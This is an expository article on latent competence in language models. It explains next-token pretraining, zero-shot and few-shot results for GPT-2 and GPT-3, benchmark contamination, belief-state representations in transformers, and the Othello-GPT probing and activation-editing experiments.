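# Latent competence from predictive pretraining: what models learn about physics, engineering and people by predicting text

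## What does it mean for a model to have an ability it was never trained for?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word, word piece or symbol) that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, only to predict the next token. Such models can also translate, summarise, add numbers and answer questions about physics, although nobody set any of these as a training task. Some of these abilities show up at once, while others appear only after someone finds the right prompt or trains the model a little further. The second kind are called latent competence, which means abilities that a model does not show by default but that people can bring out with far less effort than it would take to teach them from scratch.

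Researchers disagree about how far such abilities go and how much of them is recall of similar text. Part of the disagreement is over what "never trained" and "latent" mean. A model can be "never trained" for a task in a weak or a very strong sense, and the meanings of "latent" vary as widely, so people easily take evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

### How a language model learns

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, use the sentence "The square root of 4 is 2" as an example of what prediction can teach. The model receives everything up to "is" and spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. The training text itself supplies the answer, "2", so nobody has to label anything. The loss for this one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Averaged over a sequence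 of $T$ predictions, it is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

Here $w_1,\dots,w_t$ is the text so far and $w_{t+1}$ is the next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 if the model assigns "2" a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it assigns 0.5, and 4.6 if it assigns 0.01. Gradient descent then shifts the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole body of text.

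Nothing in the formula refers to arithmetic. A model can get the same low loss on this sentence by working out the square root or by memorizing the sentence. A model can learn other things from the other sentences in the textbook's list. One ends with the name of the author of *A Room of One's Own*. Another, "The professor said that he", could teach a model to expect professors to be men.

This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining, and the model it produces is called a base model. A base model continues text, so if the prompt is a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web. Jurafsky and Martin describe two later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Instruction tuning keeps the same loss but uses a dataset of instructions paired with suitable responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses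 in which people have marked one as better, and trains the model to produce the better kind. It often does this by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that receive a high reward more likely. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Instruction tuning is one example. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In-context learning happens when a model picks up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. It changes only the context and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input. A task is zero-shot when the prompt contains an instruction but no worked examples.

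Researchers can also examine a model's activations, not just its answers. They can train a probe, a small classifier or regressor that predicts a chosen fact from the activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, so it has little capacity to compute the fact itself.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights). OpenAI had trained it "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of web text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). At the time, researchers usually got a model to do a language task by fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples of that task.

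*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) gave a reason to expect such a model to do more than write fluent prose. A system that does many tasks has to model $p(\text{output}\mid\text{input},\text{task})$, and ordinary language can express the task, the input and the output in a single string. For example, a string can contain a request to translate into French, an English sentence and its French version. The web contains many strings of roughly that form. A supervised translation system learns to predict only the last part of the string, while a language model learns to predict all of it, so a model that predicted the whole string as well as possible would also translate as well as possible. It was unclear whether a real training run would come close to that optimum.

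GPT-2 had limited ability at tasks it was never trained for. On CoQA, a set of conversations about short documents, it scored 55 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. That matched or beat three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs. People score about 89. Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 often used simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the document. Its summaries of news articles barely outscored three sentences picked at random from the article. Its translations into French were slightly worse than word-for-word substitution from a bilingual word list.

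A year later, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tried the same approach with GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion parameters. They never changed its weights for a task. They gave it each task zero-shot (with no examples), one-shot (with one worked example) and few-shot (with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100). This distinction made the term "zero-shot" more precise. Radford and colleagues had called GPT-2's translations zero-shot even though the prompts contained example pairs, because the term then meant only that the weights stayed fixed.

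| GPT-3's accuracy (%) | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Analogies from a US college entrance exam | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word whose letters have been cycled | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Restoring a reversed word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Adding examples to the prompt improves the model's performance slightly on general-knowledge questions and a great deal on most of the letter puzzles. Brown and colleagues took the large improvement on the puzzles as a sign that the model learns to do them from the prompt, since such artificial tasks are unlikely to occur in web text, although they could not confirm this. They left open whether examples generally teach the model a new task or only help it recognise one it learned in pretraining, and thought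 the balance probably differs from task to task. They thought the ability to translate must come from pretraining.

### What "never trained" can mean

In the weakest sense, a model was never trained for an ability if no training objective targeted it. Every result in the table meets this definition, and so do GPT-2's summaries, because its training never scored summaries for quality.

The claim that the training data contained no examples of the task is stronger, and translation shows how easily it fails. Radford and colleagues deliberately removed non-English pages from GPT-2's data, but still found about 10 megabytes of French, along with English pages that quote a French phrase and then explain it. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) ran a much larger search of the training data for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They found translated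 sentence pairs in only 0.34% of the training documents and fragments, but these contained more than 30 million pairs, including some for each of the 44 languages in the study.

Briakou and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the pairs. For widely written languages, removing the pairs lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's score on zero-shot translation into English by 7.4 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of translation quality. At 8 billion parameters, the drop was about 2 to 3 points in several conditions. The smaller drop suggests that larger models get more of their translation ability from text in each language separately, but 8 billion parameters is far fewer than 540 billion, so the trend may not continue to that size.

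Arithmetic is harder to classify. GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit additions right with examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 test sums in two written forms and found only 17 of them. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which looks more like calculation than lookup. So nearly all the test sums were new to the model, though it had seen addition before, because the web is full of worked sums.

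The phrase can also mean that the training data contained nothing from the domain. Ordinary web corpora contain something on almost every subject, so models trained on them cannot provide evidence of ability in this sense. The few models that can are vintage models, whose training text ends at a chosen historical date. One example is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model described in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). Its training text dates from before 1931, before electronic computers existed. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares five families of vintage models, and the largest, talkie, is less than a tenth the size of GPT-3.

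### Contamination

Even a claim about new examples depends on knowing what the training data contained. Contamination, the presence of test material or close copies of it in the training data, can make recall look like skill. Brown and colleagues meant to remove all of this material before they trained GPT-3, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. So they flagged every test item that shared a run of about 13 words with the training data, then compared GPT-3's score on the full test with its score on the items that weren't flagged.

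Brown and colleagues flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks for possible overlap with the training data, yet most scores hardly changed when only clean items were counted. Many of the overlaps were harmless. In three reading-comprehension sets, the training data contained the passages but not the questions and answers. The overlap was a real problem for the Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The training data contained 132 of them in another format, and the score on the clean items was 2.6% lower. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the clean items might be easier, which could hide an effect of memorisation.

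A search for matching word sequences also misses reworded questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports many reworded duplicates of test items in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had tried hard to filter them out. In controlled experiments, fine-tuning on such duplicates raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat. Fine-tuning on duplicates of programming problems, however, also raised scores on a second benchmark. Duplicates can therefore teach skills that extend beyond the test, but a higher score on one benchmark is weak evidence of this unless scores on a related benchmark also rise.

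### What "latent" can mean

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as present when a model's average performance over many questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. A capability is latent when prompting or steering (deliberately changing the model's activations) can bring it out, and absent when the model would need explicit training to acquire it.

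Some of the evidence requires finer distinctions. An ability is *encoded* if a probe can extract the necessary information from the model's activations. It is *reachable* if some prompt or a small amount of training gets the model to perform the task. It is present by *default* if the model shows it in response to a plain request.

A model can encode a fact and still have difficulty producing it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three instruction-tuned models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book or whom a person married. They paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. They scored the answers in two ways, using the model's output probabilities and using a linear probe on its activations. Measured knowledge was higher with the probe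 for all three models, by 40% on average, with a range of 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This result is striking but has limits. Recognising an answer is easier than producing one, and the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions. Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording for each question, so another prompt might have produced some of the missing answers.

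PaLM could translate out of English better than the customary prompt showed. That prompt labels both languages in English ("French:"). With it, PaLM's zero-shot translations averaged 31.1 on chrF, a 100-point measure of character overlap with a reference translation, and only 69% of the sentences were in the right language. Briakou and colleagues noticed that translations in the training data often label each language with its own name ("Français:"). When they used those labels, the figures rose to 45.0 and 97%. With five worked examples in the prompt, both kinds of label gave 50.3. Much of what had looked like poor translation was output in the wrong language. Radford and colleagues had similarly prompted GPT-2 to summarize articles by adding "TL;DR:", the internet abbreviation that introduces a short summary, after each one. When they left it out, the summary score fell by 6.4 points.

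Enough fine-tuning can teach a model many things it could not do before, so it can be hard to tell whether the training brought out a latent ability or created a new one. Success after fine-tuning points to a latent ability only if the same training does much less for a model without the relevant pretraining. What a model does by default is also largely the developer's choice. A base model may need a cue like "TL;DR:" to summarise a text, while the same model does it on request after instruction tuning.

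### Why the strongest systems are poor evidence about prediction

GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 were base models, so everything they could do came from next-token prediction. The strongest systems of 2026 have also had a great deal of other training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that developers mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023, adding only a little other training, and that reinforcement learning became a new focus in 2024. SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models to post-training and reinforcement learning alone, and reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same base model, GPT-4o.

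Reinforcement learning can make a model's existing abilities more reliable. Epoch AI notes in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that it can also let a model do tasks that it could not do before, however much computing power it used when run. So when a current system designs a bracket or predicts how a customer will react, pretraining may have supplied the whole ability or only the raw material for it. Researchers cannot tell which from the system's score. They can get closer to an answer by testing base models, comparing the same model before and after post-training, and studying small models whose entire training they control.

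## Why would predicting the next token teach a model about the world?

Text usually depends on facts about the thing it describes. A chess commentator's words depend on the position on the board, and a novelist's depend on who was in the library at nine o'clock. These facts are hidden states, which influence the next words even where the text never spells them out. A model that works out the hidden state from the earlier text will therefore predict the next token better, and have a lower loss, than one that doesn't. Since gradient descent lowers the loss, it should favour weights that track the state.

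*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a transcript of a conversation with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, contains the best-known version of this argument. Sutskever describes training a network to predict the next word in many different texts as "learning a world model". His example is a detective novel in which, on the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to name the culprit. A reader who has followed the clues can predict the name much better than one who knows only that a name comes next and can do little more than guess among the characters.

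Ordinary sentences pose smaller versions of the same problem. Completing "She let go of the glass and it" requires predicting a consequence, while completing "There was glass all over the floor because she had" requires inferring a cause. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) makes the general point that the same training objective can teach a model to predict actions, their effects, or the action that led from one situation to another, depending on the context.

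All of this concerns what an excellent predictor would need. It doesn't establish that training produces one.

### Prediction as compression

The argument can also be put in terms of data compression. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the link between prediction and compression, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948. Arithmetic coding turns any model that predicts the next symbol into a lossless compressor. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. In the paper's example, the text is "AIXI" and the model gives "A" a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. It then divides that interval among the possible second symbols and keeps the part for "I", from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last symbol, it writes a binary number that identifies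 the remaining interval, here 0101010. A text to which the model assigns a high probability leaves a wide interval, which takes few bits to identify.

The length of the compressed text in bits is almost exactly the cross-entropy loss, summed over the text instead of averaged and calculated with base-2 logarithms, so lowering the loss on a text is the same as shortening its compressed file.

Knowledge helps with compression because rules take less space than their consequences. Take a long list of multiplication sums. A compressor that knows only how often each digit occurs has to store every answer, while one that can multiply has to store almost nothing for the answers. Theorists have an ideal version of this, the Solomonoff predictor, which averages the predictions of all possible programs and gives a program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Its code length for any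 text $x$ satisfies

$$-\log_2 S(x)\le -\log_2 q(x)+\ell(q)$$

So the Solomonoff predictor never needs more than $\ell(q)$ bits beyond what $q$ needs, however long the text is. If a short program captures the process behind the data, the predictor soon does about as well as that program. But nobody can compute the Solomonoff predictor, and training a network by gradient descent has no such guarantee.

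To test how general a real model's compression is, Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, to compress 2,048-byte pieces of greyscale images and recorded speech. In the paper's results table, Chinchilla compressed the images to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0%. The abstract gives lower figures, 43.4% and 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3%. A transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia text to 17.0% but more than doubled the size of the images. Chinchilla must have picked up the regularities in each piece as it processed it, which is in-context learning. This is evidence of a general ability to find patterns, but it doesn't show that Chinchilla knew anything about the objects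 in the pictures.

These figures also leave out the size of the model. If the weights count as part of the compressed file, one gigabyte of data becomes about 140 gigabytes. A network that large could store a lot of text instead of learning the rules behind it. Delétang and colleagues mention an alternative method that counts the compressed size of each passage before the model trains on it, and adds only the size of the training program. By that measure, memorising a passage helps only if something like it appears later.

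### A coin with a hidden state

A small example shows exactly what a predictor gains by tracking a hidden state. Someone has two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 90% of the time, picks one with equal odds and keeps tossing it. The predictor sees only the letters H and T. After three heads, the probability that the coin is the biased one is

$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3+0.5^3}\approx 0.854$$

and the probability of another head is $0.8536\times 0.9+0.1464\times 0.5\approx 0.841$.

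A predictor that ignores past flips can do no better than give heads a probability of 0.7 every time, for an average loss of 0.611 (with natural logarithms). A predictor that works out which coin is in use gets down to about 0.509 in the long run. Nobody has to tell it that there are two coins, because training to reduce the loss rewards any change in the weights that helps tell them apart.

Now suppose that, after every toss, there is a 10% chance that the person switches to the other coin. After three heads in a row, the probability that the next toss uses the biased coin is only 0.742, and the probability that it lands heads is 0.797. The order of the tosses also matters. After three heads and a tail, the probability of the biased coin is 0.538 in any order without switching, but with switching it is 0.630 if the tail came first and 0.392 if the tail came last, because older tosses carry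 less information about the coin now in use.

The probabilities that an ideal predictor assigns to the hidden states, given everything it has seen, make up its belief state. Here that is a pair of numbers such as (0.392, 0.608). When a new token $x$ arrives, the belief state $\eta$ changes to

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},\qquad T^{(H)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.81&0.09\\0.05&0.45\end{pmatrix},\quad T^{(T)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.09&0.01\\0.05&0.45\end{pmatrix}$$

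Each entry of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process, starting from the state in that row, emits $x$ and moves to the state in that column. For example, the top left entry for heads is the chance that the biased coin lands heads (0.9) and stays in use (0.9). The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The predictor can discard the individual tosses, because the belief state contains everything about them that helps predict future tosses. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), researchers arrived at this idea independently several times, including in reinforcement learning and in computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction developed by physicists.

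### Belief states inside transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in small transformers, the type of network behind almost all large language models. When a process has three hidden states, a belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. For one such process, called Mess3, the points that an ideal predictor can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token of Mess3, then fitted a linear probe to map 64 activations in its last layer to the correct belief states. The probe's output reproduced the fractal.

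Three results count against the reasonable suspicion that a probe could produce almost any picture from 64 numbers. A probe fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled which belief state went with which input, the picture collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fit also improved gradually over training, along with the model's predictions.

Shai and colleagues used a second process to test whether the network kept more information than it needed to predict the next token. The process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1, and repeats. An ideal predictor has 36 belief states here, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. The network kept those states distinct, which it would not have done if it stored only its next prediction. Distances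 between its representations matched distances between belief states closely ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched differences in next-token probabilities poorly ($R^2=0.31$). The belief states appeared only in the combined activations of all the layers.

This is good evidence that prediction can produce such representations, but the worlds were tiny, with at most five hidden states and three different tokens. Shai and colleagues also did not change the activations to test whether the network used these representations.

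Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six ordinary open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden-state processes, most of them newly invented. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the process and the model. When Balcells and colleagues overwrote the activations with those for a different belief state, the predictions shifted to match it. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect. They had picked processes with low randomness and distinctive belief states, and the results were weaker for the smallest model. Still, ordinary pretrained models can evidently start tracking the hidden state of an unfamiliar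 process from the prompt alone.

### What the grid walkers add

A belief state summarises everything relevant to predicting the whole future, but the training loss scores only one token at a time. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines whether a network represents the full belief state or only the probabilities of the next move. The network trains on random walks on a square grid that must reach a target after exactly 20 moves. This requirement changes the odds of each move. A walker two squares to the right of the target moves left with probability 0.34 if 12 moves remain, and with certainty if only two remain. Position and time are enough to predict the rest of the walk, whatever the earlier path. The probabilities of the next move contain less information, because different positions can share them.

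The researchers trained small transformers on the first eight moves of such walks, with three versions of the rules: a single target, two possible targets, and a target with obstacles around it. Just after the first attention step, in which a transformer combines information from earlier tokens, three numbers accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations: the walker's average horizontal displacement per move, its average vertical displacement per move, and the logarithm of the time. The network represented left and right as opposite directions in its activations, and likewise up and down, so attention could compute the average displacements by averaging the moves so far. The resulting representation was nearly the same under all three sets of rules, and later layers turned it into the probabilities of the next move under the particular rules.

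In the version with obstacles, three positions allow the same next moves with the same probabilities, but the transformers still represented them differently. The researchers attribute this to the architecture, since averaging the moves takes little computation, discards their order, and gives the position with almost no extra work. They also trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. These predicted just as well, and probes could find the position in them too, but it was mixed with other information and did not form a separate stage. So a low loss doesn't determine how a network represents a world, even one as simple as a grid.

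### Where the argument can fail

If two states allow the same next tokens, a model needs to tell them apart only to predict later tokens. A recurrent network has a strong reason to do so immediately, because it can't recover information it drops from its summary. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens each time it makes a prediction, so it can wait to distinguish the states until the difference affects the next token. Shai and colleagues concede that the theory's implications are much less clear for transformers than for recurrent networks. The same question of whether a transformer has reason to separate states early arises with Othello boards that differ but have identical legal moves.

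Some states also barely affect the loss. Suppose the detective novel has eight equally likely suspects. Solving the case lowers the loss by $\ln 8\approx 2.1$ on one token, but averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens that is 0.00002 per token. Predicting spelling or grammar better would lower the loss far more, and a model with limited capacity may learn those instead. The culprit's identity does affect other sentences in the book, and the same reasoning may help with other books, so the actual reduction is larger, though it could still be small.

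Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, planted a weak hidden state in text. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions, switching to a neighbouring direction on a ring about every 20 tokens. Each token carried only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the current direction (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). A 110-million-parameter transformer trained on this text learned to track the direction only partly. The best probe had an $R^2$ of 0.49 and identified the right direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the process fully. A comparison model, trained on text where the direction jumped at random, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the tracking therefore came from recognising the eight directions, and learning the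 rule that connected them added little.

Local rules can predict almost as well as a model of the world, even when the hidden state matters. In the version of the coin example with switching, a rule that looks only at the last three tosses has a loss of 0.591, compared with about 0.589 for the ideal predictor, which uses the whole history. The short rule achieves roughly nine-tenths of the possible improvement over ignoring the past, so learning the rest would barely reduce the loss. Balcells and colleagues found something similar in the language models' outputs. For the model they discuss most, typical accuracy was no better than that of a rule using the last three to five letters. Their probes showed that the activations held more information than the outputs revealed, but the loss depends only on the outputs.

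Prediction also cannot distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same text. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden-state processes can generate any stream of tokens. For example, a cheat who controls how a fair coin lands could produce the same sequences as a biased coin. A model can learn at most which differences affect later tokens from the text alone.

Finally, a theory of ideal prediction describes only an ideal predictor. As *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out, such a theory doesn't predict how a trained network will handle sequences left out of its training data. That depends on the network's inductive bias, meaning the kind of rule it tends to learn when several rules fit the data.

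### Can a model learn meaning from form?

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) object that training a language model to predict strings "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", because the model receives only form, the strings themselves. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate by it. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages. It may pass for one of them in small talk. But when the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus does not know what sticks or bears are.

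*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys the replies. One draws on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that a word refers to something through a chain of use that leads back to the thing itself. Most people who name an ancient philosopher know very little about the person but still refer to them. A language model's words may inherit their reference in the same way from the people who wrote the training text. On Kripke's account, however, a speaker has to intend to use the name as others do, and it is disputed whether a model can intend anything. Another reply locates meaning in a concept's role among other concepts. Text contains a lot of evidence about those roles, but the original version of this theory also required links to perception and action, which a text-only model lacks.

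In the coin example, a predictor can track which coin is in use without any notion of metal or tossing, and its belief state would be the same if H and T stood for sunny and rainy days. Bender and Koller's objection bears on whether the predictor's internal states are about coins, but it doesn't show that the states are missing or useless for prediction. Pretraining minimises prediction error, but Millière and Buckner call it a "redescription fallacy" to conclude from this that predicting tokens is all a model does.

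On many philosophical accounts, an internal state represents something only if evolution or learning selected it for that job. Next-token prediction selects states for predicting text, which seems to be a different job from representing the world. Some philosophers reply that post-training can select states for representing the world, because it rewards factually accurate answers. If they are right, a base model could carry all the necessary information and still not represent the world in this strict sense.

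### LeCun's case against token prediction

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued in a 2022 position paper that predicting tokens cannot produce the structured representations that planning and reasoning require, as summarised in *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026). His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract representation of what will happen next, given an action, instead of the exact tokens or pixels.

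Dubois replies that LeCun confuses a model's interface with its representation, because a model that takes in and produces only tokens can still represent the state of the world in its activations. Experiments like those on belief states support this argument, though finding the current state in the activations doesn't show that a model can use it to compare possible actions. Dubois also argues that a language model is a world model by definition, since its states are token sequences and its only action is to add a token. This argument proves little, because a model of gibberish would also meet the definition.

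The two approaches also differ in the data they need. A system like JEPA learns from records of what an agent observed, what it did and what it observed next. Dubois estimates that about a billion such samples are available, compared with about ten trillion tokens of internet text. Text contains many accounts of what people did and what happened as a result, but the writers chose what to mention, and a model in pretraining can't try a different action and see the result. Models such as OpenAI's o3 write out intermediate steps before answering, which Dubois counts as a form of planning in text, but they learn to do this in post-training.

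## What did the Othello and chess experiments find inside the models?

A board game has a much larger hidden state than a pair of coins, but researchers can still compute it exactly. The model is given only a list of moves, but the moves so far completely determine the position. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark built from 10 million chess games, relies on this to test how well networks keep track of state. A researcher can replay the moves, work out what stands on each square and compare that with what the network represents, which nobody can do for a novel.

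Most of the experiments use Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. It is easy to tell from the list of moves which squares are full, since each move fills the square played. The colours are harder to work out, because a disc can flip many times and each flip depends on the colours of other discs at that moment.

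### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers, each with 512 activations per move, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. The tokens are arbitrary labels, and nothing in the input indicates that there is a board, that B4 and C4 are neighbours or that there are two players.

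On new games, the network's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy only on games that didn't begin with C5. Othello has four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate was only 0.02%, although the network had never seen the test sequences. Memorised games can't explain that result, but the network could still have been using a collection of statistical shortcuts about which squares tend to be playable.

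### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, only a little better than the 27% or so they got on an untrained network with random weights. They then tried a nonlinear probe, a small network with a hidden layer. Its error fell to 1.7% in the seventh layer of Othello-GPT, but stayed at about 26% on the untrained network.

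*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a nonlinear probe can do some computing, so it may have computed the board from moves that the network merely preserved. The comparison with the untrained network partly addresses this. Even random weights preserve some information about the moves, but the same kind of probe could not recover the board from it. However, a trained network might encode the moves in a form that is easier for a probe to use. A network could also contain an accurate representation of the board that has no effect on its predictions.

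### Editing the board

To find out whether the board affected the predictions, Li and colleagues changed it. They ran Othello-GPT on part of a game, paused after the fourth layer and used the probe to read the board from the activations for the latest move. They then chose one disc to flip, such as a white disc on E6, and wrote down the board they wanted the probe to report instead. Call this board $B'$. The next step was to change the activations $x$ by gradient descent:

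$$x' \leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the probe's output, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Networks are trained with the same method, but here it changes the activations instead of the weights.

Li and colleagues repeated the edit after every remaining layer, because after a single edit the next layer tended to flip the disc back. That layer also takes in activations from earlier moves, which still carry information about the original board. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on $B'$. If $B'$ allowed ten moves, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal moves were missing.

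Over 1,000 test cases, the unedited network made an average of 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board. The edits reduced the average to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no sequence of legal moves could produce the altered board, and the edits reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

This is much stronger evidence than an accurate probe, because changing a single disc in the activations changed the predictions in the way the rules require, even though the list of moves stayed the same. The impossible boards matter because the network could not have seen what people play from them. Li and colleagues also used edits to measure how much each square contributed to a prediction. For the network trained on random games, the squares that contributed most were almost exactly the ones that made the predicted move legal.

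### From black and white to mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes could read the board accurately from Li and colleagues' network if the discs were labelled differently. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, which raised the probes' accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%. Li and colleagues, using the earlier labels, had concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

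Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that is "mine" and $-1$ for one that is "yours", and let $s$ be $+1$ when Black is about to move and $-1$ when White is. The disc's colour is then $s\cdot m$, with $+1$ for black. The labels make such a difference because a weighted sum can recover $m$ or $s$ but can't multiply them. The score of 75% fits this explanation. About half the squares are full in an average position, so a probe would get about 75% by identifying the empty squares and guessing the colour of every disc.

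The simpler representation was also easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into the current player's by adding a single vector, taken from the probe, to the activations at each layer. Average errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than with gradient descent. They could also erase a disc, which reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

A failed probe may only mean that the researcher looked for the wrong variable. People naturally label the pieces on a board black and white, but the rules treat both players alike, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful for predicting legal moves. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They imagine a model of gravity in which one neuron represents the square of the distance between two objects. This representation is linear in squared distance, but a researcher looking for distance would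 call it nonlinear.

The usual linear probe also treats each square separately, so it can miss what the squares have in common. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) designed a probe that treats the square and its contents as separate concepts and combines them. In a later test on Othello-GPT, a probe of this kind reached 99.2% accuracy, compared with 99.4% for the usual linear probe, with 57.6% as many parameters. So the network's representation of the board has some structure shared by every square.

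The network can also predict legal moves without first working out the full board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues found more and more cases where the network got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board. Late in a game, most of the remaining empty squares are legal, so simpler clues may be enough to predict them. The network's internal board still affected its predictions in late positions, since editing it there reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

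### Other architectures

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, each model's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. With 2 million games, the rate was still 8% to 17%. Starting from a model pretrained on ordinary language gave no clear advantage, and with 20,000 random games, six of the seven did worse than when they started from random weights.

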